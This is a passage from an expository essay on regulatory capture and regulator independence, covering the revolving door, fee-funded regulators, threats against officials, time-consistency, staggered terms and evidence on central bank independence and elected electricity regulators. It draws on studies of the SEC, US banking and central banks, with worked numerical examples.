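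Fear of dismissal does not seem to have been the problem. Government inspectors said in a leaked draft report that first-line supervisors at the office felt "powerless to discipline poor performers". Examiners are junior staff, and commissioners may behave differently. But commissioners will also need another job when their fixed terms end, unless they are close to retirement or expect reappointment.

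### Tougher lawyers at the SEC

Evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) points partly the other way. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. When data collection ended, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had joined private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere.

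The researchers judged how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. They did not count victories, because the SEC settled 93% of the cases and a settlement can be tough or lenient.

SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won larger damages in cases that involved damages, but their cases did not differ in the likelihood of criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The results were clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. A lawyer whose future firm was three-quarters of the way up the range for this kind of work collected 28% more in damages than one whose future firm was in the middle. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. This fits the idea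 that defence firms wanted lawyers who had been tough opponents.

Able lawyers might simply get both better enforcement results and better job offers. deHaan and colleagues tried to control for ability, using education and experience, and their findings held. They also argue that the explanation matters less for policy, because either way, the lawyers who left had enforced the law vigorously while at the agency.

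But some results fit the rent-seeking hypothesis. On a few measures, enforcement was weaker when SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked near senior officials in Washington, or when the firms they joined had many former SEC staff. Contacts inside the agency would probably be worth most in these situations.

A more serious gap is that the study only covers cases after the SEC has filed charges. A lawyer could help a future employer's client far more by dropping an investigation, and the SEC does not publish the names of those it investigates but never charges. Michael Smallberg, of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO), told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached litigation. The researchers looked for indirect evidence in cases with heavy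 media coverage, which lawyers would find hard to drop, and found no difference in outcomes. This is reassuring, but it cannot replace data on investigations that ended without charges.

The patent and SEC results may be compatible. A law firm that files patents profits immediately from a lenient examiner, while a firm that defends companies in court can watch how an SEC lawyer performs against it. An official may also be good at the job in general but lenient towards one firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann found a similar pattern among patent examiners. Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues, except for the patents they granted to future and prospective employers.

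Even when the revolving door makes officials tougher, it may narrow their range of employers. According to ProMarket, "the door between the SEC and the plaintiffs' bar does not revolve", although lawyers who sue companies on behalf of investors use many of the same skills and can earn comparable money. SEC lawyers who want a well-paid career in securities litigation therefore look for work mainly at firms that defend companies.

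### Restrictions on taking industry jobs

A common response is a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not do certain work for the industry. For one year after leaving, for example, former senior SEC officials may not personally appear before the agency on a client's behalf. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* describes how the rule applied to Robert Khuzami, who joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis after running the SEC's enforcement division. He could not contact his former staff on behalf of clients, but he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes.

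A short ban also leaves most of the reward in place. A patent examiner who earns $104,000 and could earn $160,000 as an attorney would gain $56,000 a year by switching. If a rule made her wait a year, she would lose the first $56,000 but earn the higher salary for the rest of her career. A much longer ban would remove more of the incentive, but it would also make people less willing to become examiners.

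deHaan and colleagues expect that if the SEC barred its staff from moving to industry jobs, it would have to pay higher wages or accept weaker recruits. Tabakovic and Wollmann add that the prospect of a private-sector job may make patent examiners work harder. A ban would probably do the most harm where government is already short of specialists, as it is in AI.

A narrower rule might bar officials from making decisions about any firm they are discussing a job with. Such a rule would have missed much of the leniency in the patent study, because examiners also favoured nearby firms that never hired them.

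*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) compares findings from different agencies and concludes that whether the revolving door is desirable can depend on the agency, which suggests that no single rule will suit every regulator. The case for restrictions seems strongest where individual officials, such as patent examiners, make many decisions about possible employers with little supervision. Where employers mainly want people who are good at enforcement, banning officials from taking those jobs could remove a reason to enforce the law well.

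### Fees and the choice of regulator

US banking offers an unusually good test of whether regulators apply the same rules in the same way. A bank with a state charter answers to both its state's regulator and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). After a 1994 law, the state and federal agencies took turns examining many of these banks, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months, rather than both examining them every year.

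Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare state and federal ratings of the same bank. Banks normally have some choice of regulator, so a simple comparison might only show that weak banks choose lenient ones. Under the rotation, a set schedule determined which regulator examined the bank. Each examination produced a rating based on six factors, including the bank's capital and loan quality.

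Federal regulators lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state regulators, who then partly reversed the cuts by raising ratings more often. The gap was largest for ratings of management quality, which leave the most room for judgement. Under federal supervision, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital, so the ratings seem to have changed how banks behaved, or at least what they reported.

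Lenient state regulation was associated with worse outcomes and may have caused them. States whose regulators were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and a larger share of their banks failed to repay the government's emergency support after the financial crisis. Among individual banks, a wider gap between state and federal ratings predicted later distress.

The case for tenure depends partly on why state regulators are lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment explained more of the leniency than anything else they examined, and that state agencies with less money and expertise were also more lenient. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, and they counted the revolving door as corruption. A state regulator who spares a weak bank because closing it would cost jobs may be making a mistake, but the bank has not necessarily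 captured her. Secure tenure would not give her more staff, and it would ease her concern about jobs only if that concern came from politicians who could dismiss her.

The study shows how much could depend on a bank's choice of regulator, though it does not measure the effect of fees. Banks can switch between state and national charters, and their decisions to enter or move to a state were related to how much that state's regulator differed from the federal ones. A regulator funded by fees from the banks it supervises also loses income when one leaves. For example, if an agency raises $200 million a year in fees and its largest bank pays $20 million, it would lose a tenth of its budget if that bank left, and may have to dismiss staff. Even if the head of the agency cannot be fired, they might hesitate to upset that bank.

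According to Kwak, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which regulated savings banks before the financial crisis, apparently tried to attract fee-paying "customers" with the promise of lax regulation. It let one of them, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection so that the bank looked healthier than it was and avoided further restrictions. The OTS also supervised Washington Mutual, which had $300 billion in assets when it became the largest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delayed action caused by inconsistent oversight from the OTS and the FDIC. Both cases fit the theory about fees, but neither separates the effect of fees from the effect of the agency's general belief in light regulation.

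Fees give a firm influence over its regulator mainly when the firm can switch to another regulator and take its fees with it. A compulsory levy on every firm in an industry doesn't give any single firm the same influence. But if legislators must approve the regulator's spending each year, firms can lobby for cuts, as happened to the regulator of the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

### Sharing the industry's outlook

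Kwak suggests that cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's assumptions, works through identity, status and relationships. Officials are more likely to accept an argument from someone they see as part of their group, look up to, or will meet again.

Kwak cites studies for each of these. The Swiss army assigned trainee officers to platoons at random, and the officers trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others. In another experiment, participants offered more money to people whom the organisers had labelled "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, though the labels were effectively random. Supermarket cashiers' productivity depended on that of the cashiers directly behind them, who could watch them work, but only if the two often shared shifts.

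Before the financial crisis, all three influences probably favoured American banks. Regulators had often attended the same universities as bankers, or expected to work with them one day. Finance was highly paid and glamorous, and famous economists supported its arguments for deregulation. Consumers had no federal agency whose main task was to protect them in financial matters until Congress created one in 2010. When the new agency's staff visited a large bank that year, an employee of the bank's existing regulator told an executive, "No, I'm one of you," after he mistook the employee for one of the visitors.

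This is good evidence of how one official saw himself or herself, but not of how that self-image affected any decision. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove cultural capture determined the outcome. In 2003, for example, the regulator of national banks received more than 2,700 letters about its plan to exempt those banks from many state laws. Excluding form letters, most opposed the plan, but the regulator kept its central part. Cultural capture could explain that decision, or the regulator may have sincerely believed that one set of rules is better than fifty.

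The patent study partly separates sympathy from self-interest. Only examiners who later left the patent office favoured firms near their old universities. Loyalty to the area should have influenced those who stayed too, so career incentives explain the pattern better than sympathy does. But proximity to a law firm is a crude measure of sharing its outlook, and patent examiners do not spend years in the same building as a single company, as some bank examiners do.

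Sympathy may matter more at the top of an agency. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive and turned to the choice of division heads, a risk they thought others had overlooked. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes their concern as cultural bias. A division head's assumptions can influence which cases and rules the agency considers at all, and no study of individual lawyers' cases would detect this influence.

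Tenure does not prevent cultural capture and may sometimes encourage it. An official who stays for many years has more time to make friends in the industry, but also more time to build expertise. Kwak expects officials' outlook to matter most when an issue is complicated and the agency has little capacity to assess it, because officials then rely on people they trust. More expert staff should therefore help, especially if they come from varied backgrounds, and so should a group that regularly argues against the industry. Kwak suggests that environmental regulators face less of this problem because large environmental groups can sometimes appear before them as often as companies do.

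### Threats

Firms can also punish an official who refuses them. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models a pressure group that can both bribe and punish. The title, which means "silver or lead?", refers to the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and other officials.

Suppose that doing what the group wants costs the official c, which includes her guilt and the risk of getting caught. The group offers her a bribe b if she agrees and threatens a punishment worth p to her if she refuses. Her salary w is the same in either case, so she agrees if:

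w + b − c ≥ w − p, or equivalently b ≥ c − p.

Each dollar of threatened harm therefore reduces the necessary bribe by a dollar. Suppose c is $100,000. A group that makes no threats has to pay $100,000, while one that can threaten $70,000 of harm has to pay only $30,000. The official is then $70,000 worse off than if the group had left her alone, whether she agrees or refuses.

Threats thus let groups gain influence that they could not have afforded through bribes alone. They also make public office less attractive. In the model, people with good alternatives do not apply, so the quality of officials falls. Threats still cost the group something, because some officials will refuse or be unable to agree, and the group must then pay to punish them.

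In Dal Bó and colleagues' starkest example, the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded in 2002 that 463 mayors resign. Within two months it had killed two mayors, and 222 of the 463 had resigned. Their model also covers legal harassment and smear campaigns in the media, which are more likely than violence to matter for regulators in most rich countries.

Lawsuits and public criticism, unlike violence, can be legitimate. Companies are entitled to challenge a regulator in court, and the public may benefit when a court strikes down an unlawful rule. Journalists and firms are also entitled to criticise officials, and the criticism may be true. A lawsuit resembles a threat in the model when the firm brings it to harm an official personally, whatever its merits. Such attacks can backfire, because they may suggest to the public that the official is honest. A company that attacks an official may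 also have to deal with her agency for years afterwards, unlike a cartel that drives a judge out of office.

During Argentina's economic collapse in 2002, banks could easily take legal action against the central bank officials who supervised them. Mario Blejer, the central bank's president, asked for legal immunity for its directors, partly because two board seats were empty and he was struggling to recruit good people. Congress refused, and he resigned. This fits the prediction that threats deter able officials, but the banking crisis could also have deterred them.

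Immunity protects corrupt officials as well as honest ones. Dal Bó and colleagues find that it still reduces corruption if the courts are weak, because groups can manipulate cases against honest officials and the courts catch few corrupt ones anyway. Where courts work well, the argument for broad immunity is much weaker. A narrower alternative is for the state to pay the legal costs of officials who are sued over decisions they made in good faith.

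Tenure helps more with threats than with the other channels of influence. A smear campaign often aims to get an official sacked, and for-cause protection makes that harder unless the accusers can show real misconduct. But that protection does not pay her legal bills or restore her reputation, and she may still resign.

Removing one method of influence can also push groups towards another. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement, but also suffered more violence from criminal groups. This result applies only loosely to ordinary companies, but a firm that can no longer have an official dismissed has more reason to try to hire her, persuade her or wear her down.

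### Safeguards for each channel

The table sets out what tenure can do about each channel and which other measures address it more directly.

| Channel | Effect of secure tenure | More direct safeguard | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding findings | Little, unless someone discovers the concealment | Reward disclosure, or reduce what the firm gains from secrecy | Firms may have less reason to cut costs |
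| One-sided information | None | Expert staff and funding for groups that oppose the industry | Expensive |
| Future jobs | Little, and a fixed term eventually ends | Cooling-off periods, higher pay, and closer review of decisions | Bans may deter good recruits |
| Fees and choice of regulator | Little, because the agency still loses income | A compulsory levy, with no right to switch regulator | Legislators may still control the budget |
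| Shared outlook | None, or possibly harmful | Staff from varied backgrounds, and a colleague assigned to argue the other side | Hard to tell whether it works |
| Lawsuits and smear campaigns | Some, if the aim is dismissal | Payment of legal costs, or limited immunity | May protect officials who deserve to be sued |

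## What fixed terms and protection from dismissal do

Secure tenure mainly protects a regulator from a government that sets it up and later wants it to go easy on a firm. It does little about firms' direct influence on the agency. Economists treat the government's change of mind as a problem of credible commitment, and they worked out much of the theory for inflation before applying it to regulators.

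### Promises that governments want to break

A government can gain by making a promise and gain again later by breaking it. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gave the standard analysis of this time-consistency problem, part of the work that won them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built there, but once houses exist, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People would stay away if they believed the government would never build the levees. They expect it to give in, so they build houses, and the government then builds the levees. This happens even though the government picks the best option it has left at each point and nobody is short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the reason to limit policymakers' discretion is "not that they are stupid or evil".

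A safety rule can fail in the same way. Suppose a legislature gives train companies five years to fit better brakes. Companies that expect an extension will wait instead of buying the brakes, and when the deadline arrives the government must either extend it or stop the trains.

Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls when inflation is higher than people expected:

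u = u* + λ(πᵉ − π)

Here u is unemployment, u* is its normal rate, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and λ measures how strongly unexpected inflation affects unemployment. Suppose u* is 5%, λ is 0.5, and the harm to the public is the square of the inflation rate plus eight times the unemployment rate.

| People expect | Officials deliver | Unemployment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
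| 0% inflation | 0% | 5% | 40 |
| 0% inflation | 2% | 4% | 36 |
| 2% inflation | 2% | 5% | 44 |
| 2% inflation | 0% | 6% | 48 |

If people believe officials who promise stable prices, the officials can reduce the harm from 40 to 36 by breaking the promise. With these numbers, 2% inflation is the officials' best choice whatever people expect. People can work this out, so they expect 2% from the start. The harm is then 44, because unemployment is the same as under stable prices and there is inflation as well. The country would have done better if the officials had been unable to break their promise.

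Kydland and Prescott therefore wanted policymakers to follow rules that were slow to change and simple enough for everyone to see a breach. They suggested that Congress could legislate the rules for monetary and fiscal policy, with a two-year delay before they took effect. Their argument supports rules, which do not need an independent official to apply them.

### The conservative central banker

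*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed that society can sometimes do better by appointing a central banker who minds inflation more than the public does. If a banker in the example above gave inflation four times the public's weight, she would choose 0.5% rather than 2%. People would not have to trust her promise of low inflation, because she would have little wish to break it. They would expect 0.5%, and the harm to the public would be 40.25, almost as low as if officials could bind themselves completely.

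The drawback is that a banker who gives inflation more weight than the public does responds worse to unexpected events. Suppose a jump in oil prices forces the central bank to split four percentage points between extra inflation and extra unemployment, and the harm to the public is the sum of the squares of the two. An even split of two points each gives a harm of 4 + 4 = 8. A banker who gives inflation three times the public's weight would allow one point of inflation and three of unemployment, for a harm of 10. One who cared only about inflation would put all four points on unemployment, for a harm of 16. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a "large, but finite" weight.

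Later economists disputed whether a conservative banker is the best solution. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* argues that a well-chosen inflation target can remove the excess inflation without making employment less stable. Herrendorf and Lockwood reply in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* that a conservative banker can still help if the government cannot write instructions for every circumstance.

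Rogoff's solution depends on the central banker keeping her job. Once people expect low inflation, the government would gain from surprise inflation and has a reason to replace her with someone willing to create it. Tenure prevents this, but it helps only if the government chose the right person.

### From central banks to regulators

The idea applies first to companies that build expensive networks. Suppose a telephone network costs $500 million to build and $20 million a year to run, and the government promises prices that will bring in $80 million a year. Once the network is built, the government could cut prices until the company receives only $25 million a year. The company would keep operating, because that still covers its running costs, but it would never recover what it spent on construction. A company that expects this won't build the network.

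*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) studied this risk, which it calls administrative expropriation, in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. It found that telephone companies could perform satisfactorily under many kinds of regulatory procedure, as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. *The Institutions of Regulation* concludes from this work that the details of pricing rules matter only once officials' discretion is effectively limited.

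Tenure is one such limit, but a country may be able to do without it. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) attributes commitment in Britain to the courts' tradition of upholding contracts. That commitment survived changes of regulators and government officials, so long as changes in government did not last too long.

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued more broadly, in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), that the time-consistency problem is a reason why democracies need some institutions that electoral majorities do not control. Majone (2000) applied the idea to the European Commission. He thought its growing involvement in party politics threatened its credibility, and he wanted it to delegate more power to independent European agencies. Majone (1998) accepts that such delegation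 raises new problems of democratic legitimacy.

Independent regulators were rare in Europe in the early 1980s and common by 2000. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (Gilardi 2005) attributes this partly to governments that wanted to reassure investors as they privatised utilities. But governments also wanted to protect their policies from their successors, and they copied one another. The spread of independent regulators is therefore weak evidence that these regulators make governments' promises credible.

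### Where the comparison weakens

A central bank can have a single target that statisticians measure every month, so everyone can see that something has gone wrong if inflation reaches 6% against a target of 2%. A safety regulator has no equivalent, because it has to weigh deaths and injuries against costs, and the accidents it prevents never appear in any statistics. If a medicines regulator approves a drug with less evidence than usual, outsiders may not know for years whether it gave in to pressure or made a sensible exception. Kydland and Prescott's requirement that a breach be obvious is therefore hard to meet in safety regulation.

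The promise also protects different people. In the telephone example, it protects the company from a government that wants to please consumers with low prices. When tenure is meant as a defence against powerful firms, the firm wants the promise broken. This changes the consequences for a government that breaks it. Investors who lose trust stop investing, which the government soon notices, but train passengers who lose trust in a safety regulator may keep taking the train because they have no other way to get to work.

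Finally, the regulators a government appoints may not be the right people to keep its promise. Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, points out that governments normally prefer to delegate to officials who share their goals, which political scientists call the ally principle. But commitment works only if the official is not prone to the same changes of mind as the government, and the government cannot influence her decisions. A government that gives a friend of the industry seven years of secure tenure is probably committing itself to her preferences rather than to the mandate.

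### When an official will enforce

A simple rule shows what protection from dismissal can add. Suppose a commissioner is deciding whether to bring a case against a powerful firm. Let V be what bringing it is worth to her, in satisfaction or reputation. Let p be the chance that the government dismisses her for it, and R what the rest of her term is worth, meaning how much better off she is in the job than out of it. She brings the case if:

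V > p × R

Say the job is worth $100,000 a year more to her than her next-best option and she has five years left, so R is $500,000. Bringing the case is worth $100,000 to her. If the government can dismiss her at will and there is a 25% chance it does, her expected loss is $125,000 and she drops the case. If for-cause protection reduces the chance to 2%, her expected loss is $10,000 and she brings it.

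A long term strengthens an official only if the government cannot easily cut it short. Without protection from dismissal, a long term can make her more timid. With ten years left and a 25% chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $250,000. With one year left, it is only $25,000, and she would bring the case.

Protection probably makes less difference in practice than it does in law. In *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow points out that dismissing officials hurts presidents politically even when those officials serve at will, and that officials with for-cause protection usually resign if the president asks them to. If the true chances of dismissal in the example were 15% without protection and 8% with it, the expected losses would be $75,000 and $40,000. Protection would then change the outcome only for cases worth between $40,000 and $75,000 to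 her. With or without protection, she would bring cases worth more than that, including the one above, and drop cases worth less.

V can also depend on the government. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wrote that, like any agency head, he naturally preferred the White House to approve of his agenda. A commissioner who belongs to the president's party may want to help it or to get another government job. Barkow still thinks protection gives officials more confidence to resist a president, but she warns against relying on it alone.

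### Reappointment and the next job

A commissioner who cannot be dismissed may still want a second term. Let r be the amount by which bringing the case reduces her chance of reappointment, and N the value of a second term. Let q be the amount by which it reduces her chance of a later job in the industry, and J the value of that job. She now brings the case if:

V > (p × R) + (r × N) + (q × J)

A second seven-year term at the same $100,000 a year would be worth $700,000 to her. If the case reduces her chance of getting one by 10 percentage points, it costs her an expected $70,000.

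Suppose an industry job is worth $400,000 more to the regulator than her alternatives, and having brought the case lowers her chance of getting one by 20 percentage points if she looks for it. If her term is renewable, she may have an even chance of being reappointed and not needing the job, so bringing the case costs her about $40,000 on average. If the law allows only one term, she will certainly need another job when it ends, and the expected cost doubles to $80,000.

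| Expected cost of bringing the case | At will, renewable term | Protected, renewable term | Protected, single term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | $125,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Lost reappointment | $70,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Lost industry job | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Total | $235,000 | $120,000 | $90,000 |

The case is worth $100,000 to her, so she brings it only under a single protected term. But that result depends on what the industry pays. If the industry job were worth $1.2 million more than the alternatives, the total pressure on her would be $200,000 with a renewable term and $250,000 with a single one. With these numbers, a single term reduces the total only if the job is worth less than $700,000 above the alternatives.

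Whether bringing a case helps or hurts an official's later job prospects may also differ between agencies. Some law firms seem to prefer tough officials when they recruit from the SEC, and a single term then strengthens an official's incentive to bring the case. Where firms reward leniency, as in the patent office, a legislature that adopts single terms has more reason to restrict later employment, although both measures make the job less attractive.

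A single term also forces out good commissioners along with bad ones, so nobody can reward a commissioner for doing well by reappointing her.

### How long staggering delays a new government

The number of seats and the length of the terms determine how much staggering slows a new government. If a commission has n seats and evenly spaced terms of T years, one term expires every T/n years. With five seats and seven-year terms, that is every 1.4 years.

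A new president may take office just before a term expires or just after. The first seat therefore becomes available between 0 and 1.4 years into the presidency, the second between 1.4 and 2.8, and the third between 2.8 and 4.2. The third seat gives the president's appointees a majority, so a president who serves only four years will usually get a majority late in the presidency and sometimes won't get one at all.

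The Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven seats and fourteen-year terms.

| | Five seats, seven-year terms | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| One term expires every | 1.4 years | 2 years |
| Seats needed for a majority | 3 | 4 |
| New president's appointees gain a majority after | 2.8 to 4.2 years | 6 to 8 years |

If all members served full terms, a one-term president could fill two of the board's seats, less than a majority, and a two-term president would reach a majority only in the last two years. Congress extended the governors' terms from ten years to fourteen in 1935 and removed two Treasury officials from the board. A regulated industry can evidently want its regulator to be independent of the government, since the bankers' association had asked for the removal at the hearings, arguing that so powerful a board needed "absolute independence" from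 politics.

The FTC's terms are not evenly spaced, so a new president would wait between two and five years for a third seat there.

These figures measure how long a president needs to appoint a majority personally, but the president's party can gain control much sooner. If a five-member commission has three members from the old governing party and two from the new president's, the president needs to replace only one of the three, and one of their terms might be the first to expire.

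Early departures shorten the delay further. According to Barkow, the average presidential appointee leaves after about two years. Commissioners may stay longer, but if they also left after about two years, a five-seat commission would have a vacancy about every five months. A new president could then appoint a majority in roughly a year, whatever term Congress had set. Members can also resign just before an election to let a friendly president pick their replacements, or stay on to try to deny an unfriendly president the choice.

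### Appointments, vacancies and quorums

Tenure protects whoever holds the seat, so if a government appoints commissioners who sympathise with a firm, a later government that wants the mandate enforced has to wait for their terms to end. *Agency Hygiene (2010)*, a response to Barkow, observes that her proposals for preventing capture leave open what to do with an agency that firms have already captured. Congress could redesign the agency, but might take a very long time.

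Appointments can greatly affect a regulator's decisions. Barkow cites a study of the FCC which found that partisanship accounted for roughly 75% of its non-unanimous decisions. This suggests that it matters which president fills a seat, though it does not show whether firms benefited. A firm that cannot have a hostile commissioner dismissed can wait for her term to end and lobby over who replaces her.

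A government can also stop a commission from acting without dismissing anyone, by leaving seats empty. Suppose a five-member commission needs a quorum of three. If the president nominates nobody and members leave when their terms expire, the commission loses its power to act when the third seat becomes empty, 2.8 to 4.2 years into the presidency. If two seats are already vacant, one departure is enough. Firms that would rather have no regulator benefit from this.

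Letting commissioners stay on until a successor takes over, as the FTC's do, prevents some of these vacancies. But once a commissioner's term has expired, the president can end her service at any time by getting the Senate to confirm a replacement, so she has some of the same reasons for caution as an official without protection from dismissal.

### Budgets and White House review

Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, said its overseers in Congress constantly threatened to cut its budget if it regulated aggressively. One threat came when the SEC tried to introduce rules on auditor independence. Even a commissioner who cares only about her mandate may drop a case, for the public's sake, if bringing it would lead to a budget cut that left the agency without the staff for ten others.

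Congress may have little interest in giving up this power. Barkow reports research on agencies created between 1947 and 1990, which found that Congress made them independent more often when different parties held Congress and the presidency. This fits the idea that legislators use independence partly to keep power away from a president they oppose. Firms with allies in Congress may lose little when an agency is made independent, and may gain if the president was the one enforcing its mandate.

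Presidents can also influence rules through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews the costs and benefits of proposed rules. Barkow cites a 2009 audit in which the office's review led to significant changes in eight of twelve rules. When she wrote, presidents had chosen to exempt many independent agencies from this review, but protection from dismissal did not always bring an exemption. The head of the Social Security Administration, which pays state pensions, could be dismissed only for cause, yet the agency complied with presidential orders on regulatory review.

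It makes more sense to treat independence as a matter of degree than to sort agencies into independent and dependent ones. An agency may have commissioners who are protected from dismissal but no control over its budget, or a head who can be dismissed at will but a reliable source of income. If a firm's allies sit on the committee that approves spending, the agency with the reliable income could be harder for the firm to influence.

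Barkow argues that other features of an agency's design, which she calls equalising factors, do more than the traditional ones to prevent capture when all the organised pressure comes from one side. They include:

- where the agency's money comes from;
- who may serve as a senior official, and what jobs they may take afterwards;
- how the agency relates to other federal agencies;
- how it relates to state officials;
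- whether it can build political support, for example by publishing information that attracts public attention or by giving advocates for the public a place inside the agency.

Secure funding protects an agency even if the firms it regulates have captured it. A second agency with overlapping powers may catch the first one's failures, but the two may also compete to be lenient.

### Changing the statute

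A legislature that created a commission can abolish it, shorten its members' terms or take away its powers. In 1995 the economist Bennett McCallum made the general objection that delegation merely moves the commitment problem somewhere else. A government tempted to break a promise about inflation will be just as tempted to break its promise to leave the central bank alone.

Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, tested McCallum's objection in a model where a government finds it as hard to reverse a decision to delegate as to reverse a policy, and found that the objection holds under certain conditions. In practice the two may not be equally hard. A president can pressure a commissioner by telephone in an afternoon, while amending a US statute takes both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. A firm that wants one case dropped will rarely think it worth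 seeking an amendment, but a firm whose whole business depends on the regulator's mandate might, as might an industry with allies in both houses.

Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay would help here if a legislature applied it to changes in a regulator's tenure or powers. In the United States, the delay would always include a congressional election, so opponents of a change would have a chance to reverse it before it took effect. But the legislature could also repeal the delay itself, unless the constitution prevented it.

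## Measured effects of regulatory independence

Economists have tried to measure whether governments actually leave independent regulators alone, and whether anyone benefits when they do. They started with central banks, because almost every country has one and publishes its inflation rate.

### Central banks and inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared ratings of central bank independence with average inflation in sixteen OECD countries, most of them rich democracies. Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence* charts the inflation averages for 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent banks, averaged about 3% a year. Italy, New Zealand and Spain, with some of the least independent, averaged between 7% and 9%. Inflation was also more variable where politicians controlled the bank.

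Independence made little difference to the level or variability of growth and unemployment. This is slightly surprising, since Rogoff expected a conservative central banker to make unemployment less stable. But sixteen countries are too few to rule out a modest effect of that kind.

They are also too few to settle whether independence caused the low inflation. Suppose independence has no effect on inflation, which is 3% in ten countries with careful governments and 9% in ten with careless ones. If eight of the careful governments and two of the careless ones create independent central banks, inflation will average 4.2% in the countries with independent banks and 7.8% in the rest.

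The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly objects that the studies may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation. It adds that some samples mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates. A central bank that must defend a fixed exchange rate has little control over inflation, even if it is legally independent.

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) measures legal and actual independence separately. For legal independence, it scores central bank laws in 72 countries over four decades. For actual independence, it uses how often the governor changed and a questionnaire sent to specialists in 23 countries. If a country has had five governors in ten years, the average governor has lasted two years, whatever term the law sets. Legal independence was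 associated with lower inflation in industrial countries, but not in developing ones.

Turnover is an imperfect measure too. A governor who obeys every instruction may keep the job for decades, so low turnover can mean either independence or submission. Governments may also sack governors because inflation is high, in which case inflation causes the turnover.

Later work on wider samples has been less encouraging than the early results. VoxEU's *Central bank independence and transparency* reports a "puzzlingly weak or non-existent relationship" between independence and inflation, both in the 1980s data that Cukierman and colleagues collected and in more recent data.

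*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) offers a plausible explanation. A government that courts and legislatures barely restrain can ignore a new central bank law, while one they restrain tightly was probably not causing much inflation before the reform. Reform should therefore matter most in countries between these extremes, and that is where inflation fell. Government spending tended to rise in the same countries, a pattern the paper calls a seesaw effect. The rise suggests that politicians found another way to satisfy their supporters.

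The central bank studies are mainly evidence about premise 3, that secure tenure removes the punishment officials fear, and the seesaw effect counts somewhat against premise 4. The studies provide almost no evidence on premise 2, because the pressure for inflation in them comes from governments, not powerful firms.

### Elected and appointed electricity regulators

American states regulate electricity prices through commissions. Voters elect the commissioners in some states, and politicians appoint them in others. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, compared the two systems using data from the states over time. They found that states with elected regulators had policies more favourable to consumers, including lower electricity prices.

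Their explanation is that when a politician appoints the regulator, voters have to judge regulation together with everything else the politician does. For example, suppose a state has a million voters. An electricity price that is generous to the company would cost 990,000 of them about $30 a year each, and would bring $3,000 a year to each of the other 10,000, who own shares in the company or work for it.

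If the governor appoints the commissioner, a voter who likes the governor's school policy will not switch parties over $30, but some of the 10,000 people with $3,000 at stake might. The governor therefore gains votes by choosing someone friendly to the company, even though 99% of voters would prefer someone else. If voters elect the commissioner separately, electricity is the only issue, and a candidate who promises low prices has 990,000 people on her side.

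This differs from Olson's argument about organising, because the company can win without a campaign if its supporters care enough to change their votes.

In 49 US states between 1970 and 1997, elected regulators also set lower electricity prices than appointed ones and passed on less of any change in costs. But states with access to cheaper ways of generating electricity were more likely to elect their regulators, so a simple comparison of prices would exaggerate the effect of elections.

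The electricity evidence supports premise 2, since it suggests that firms benefit when elected politicians, rather than voters, choose the regulator. It gives less support to the case for tenure, because the arrangement that produced lower prices made commissioners answer more directly to voters, whereas tenure is meant to shelter them. For-cause protection would also leave the bundling problem largely unsolved, because a governor who can't dismiss a commissioner can still choose one who favors the company.

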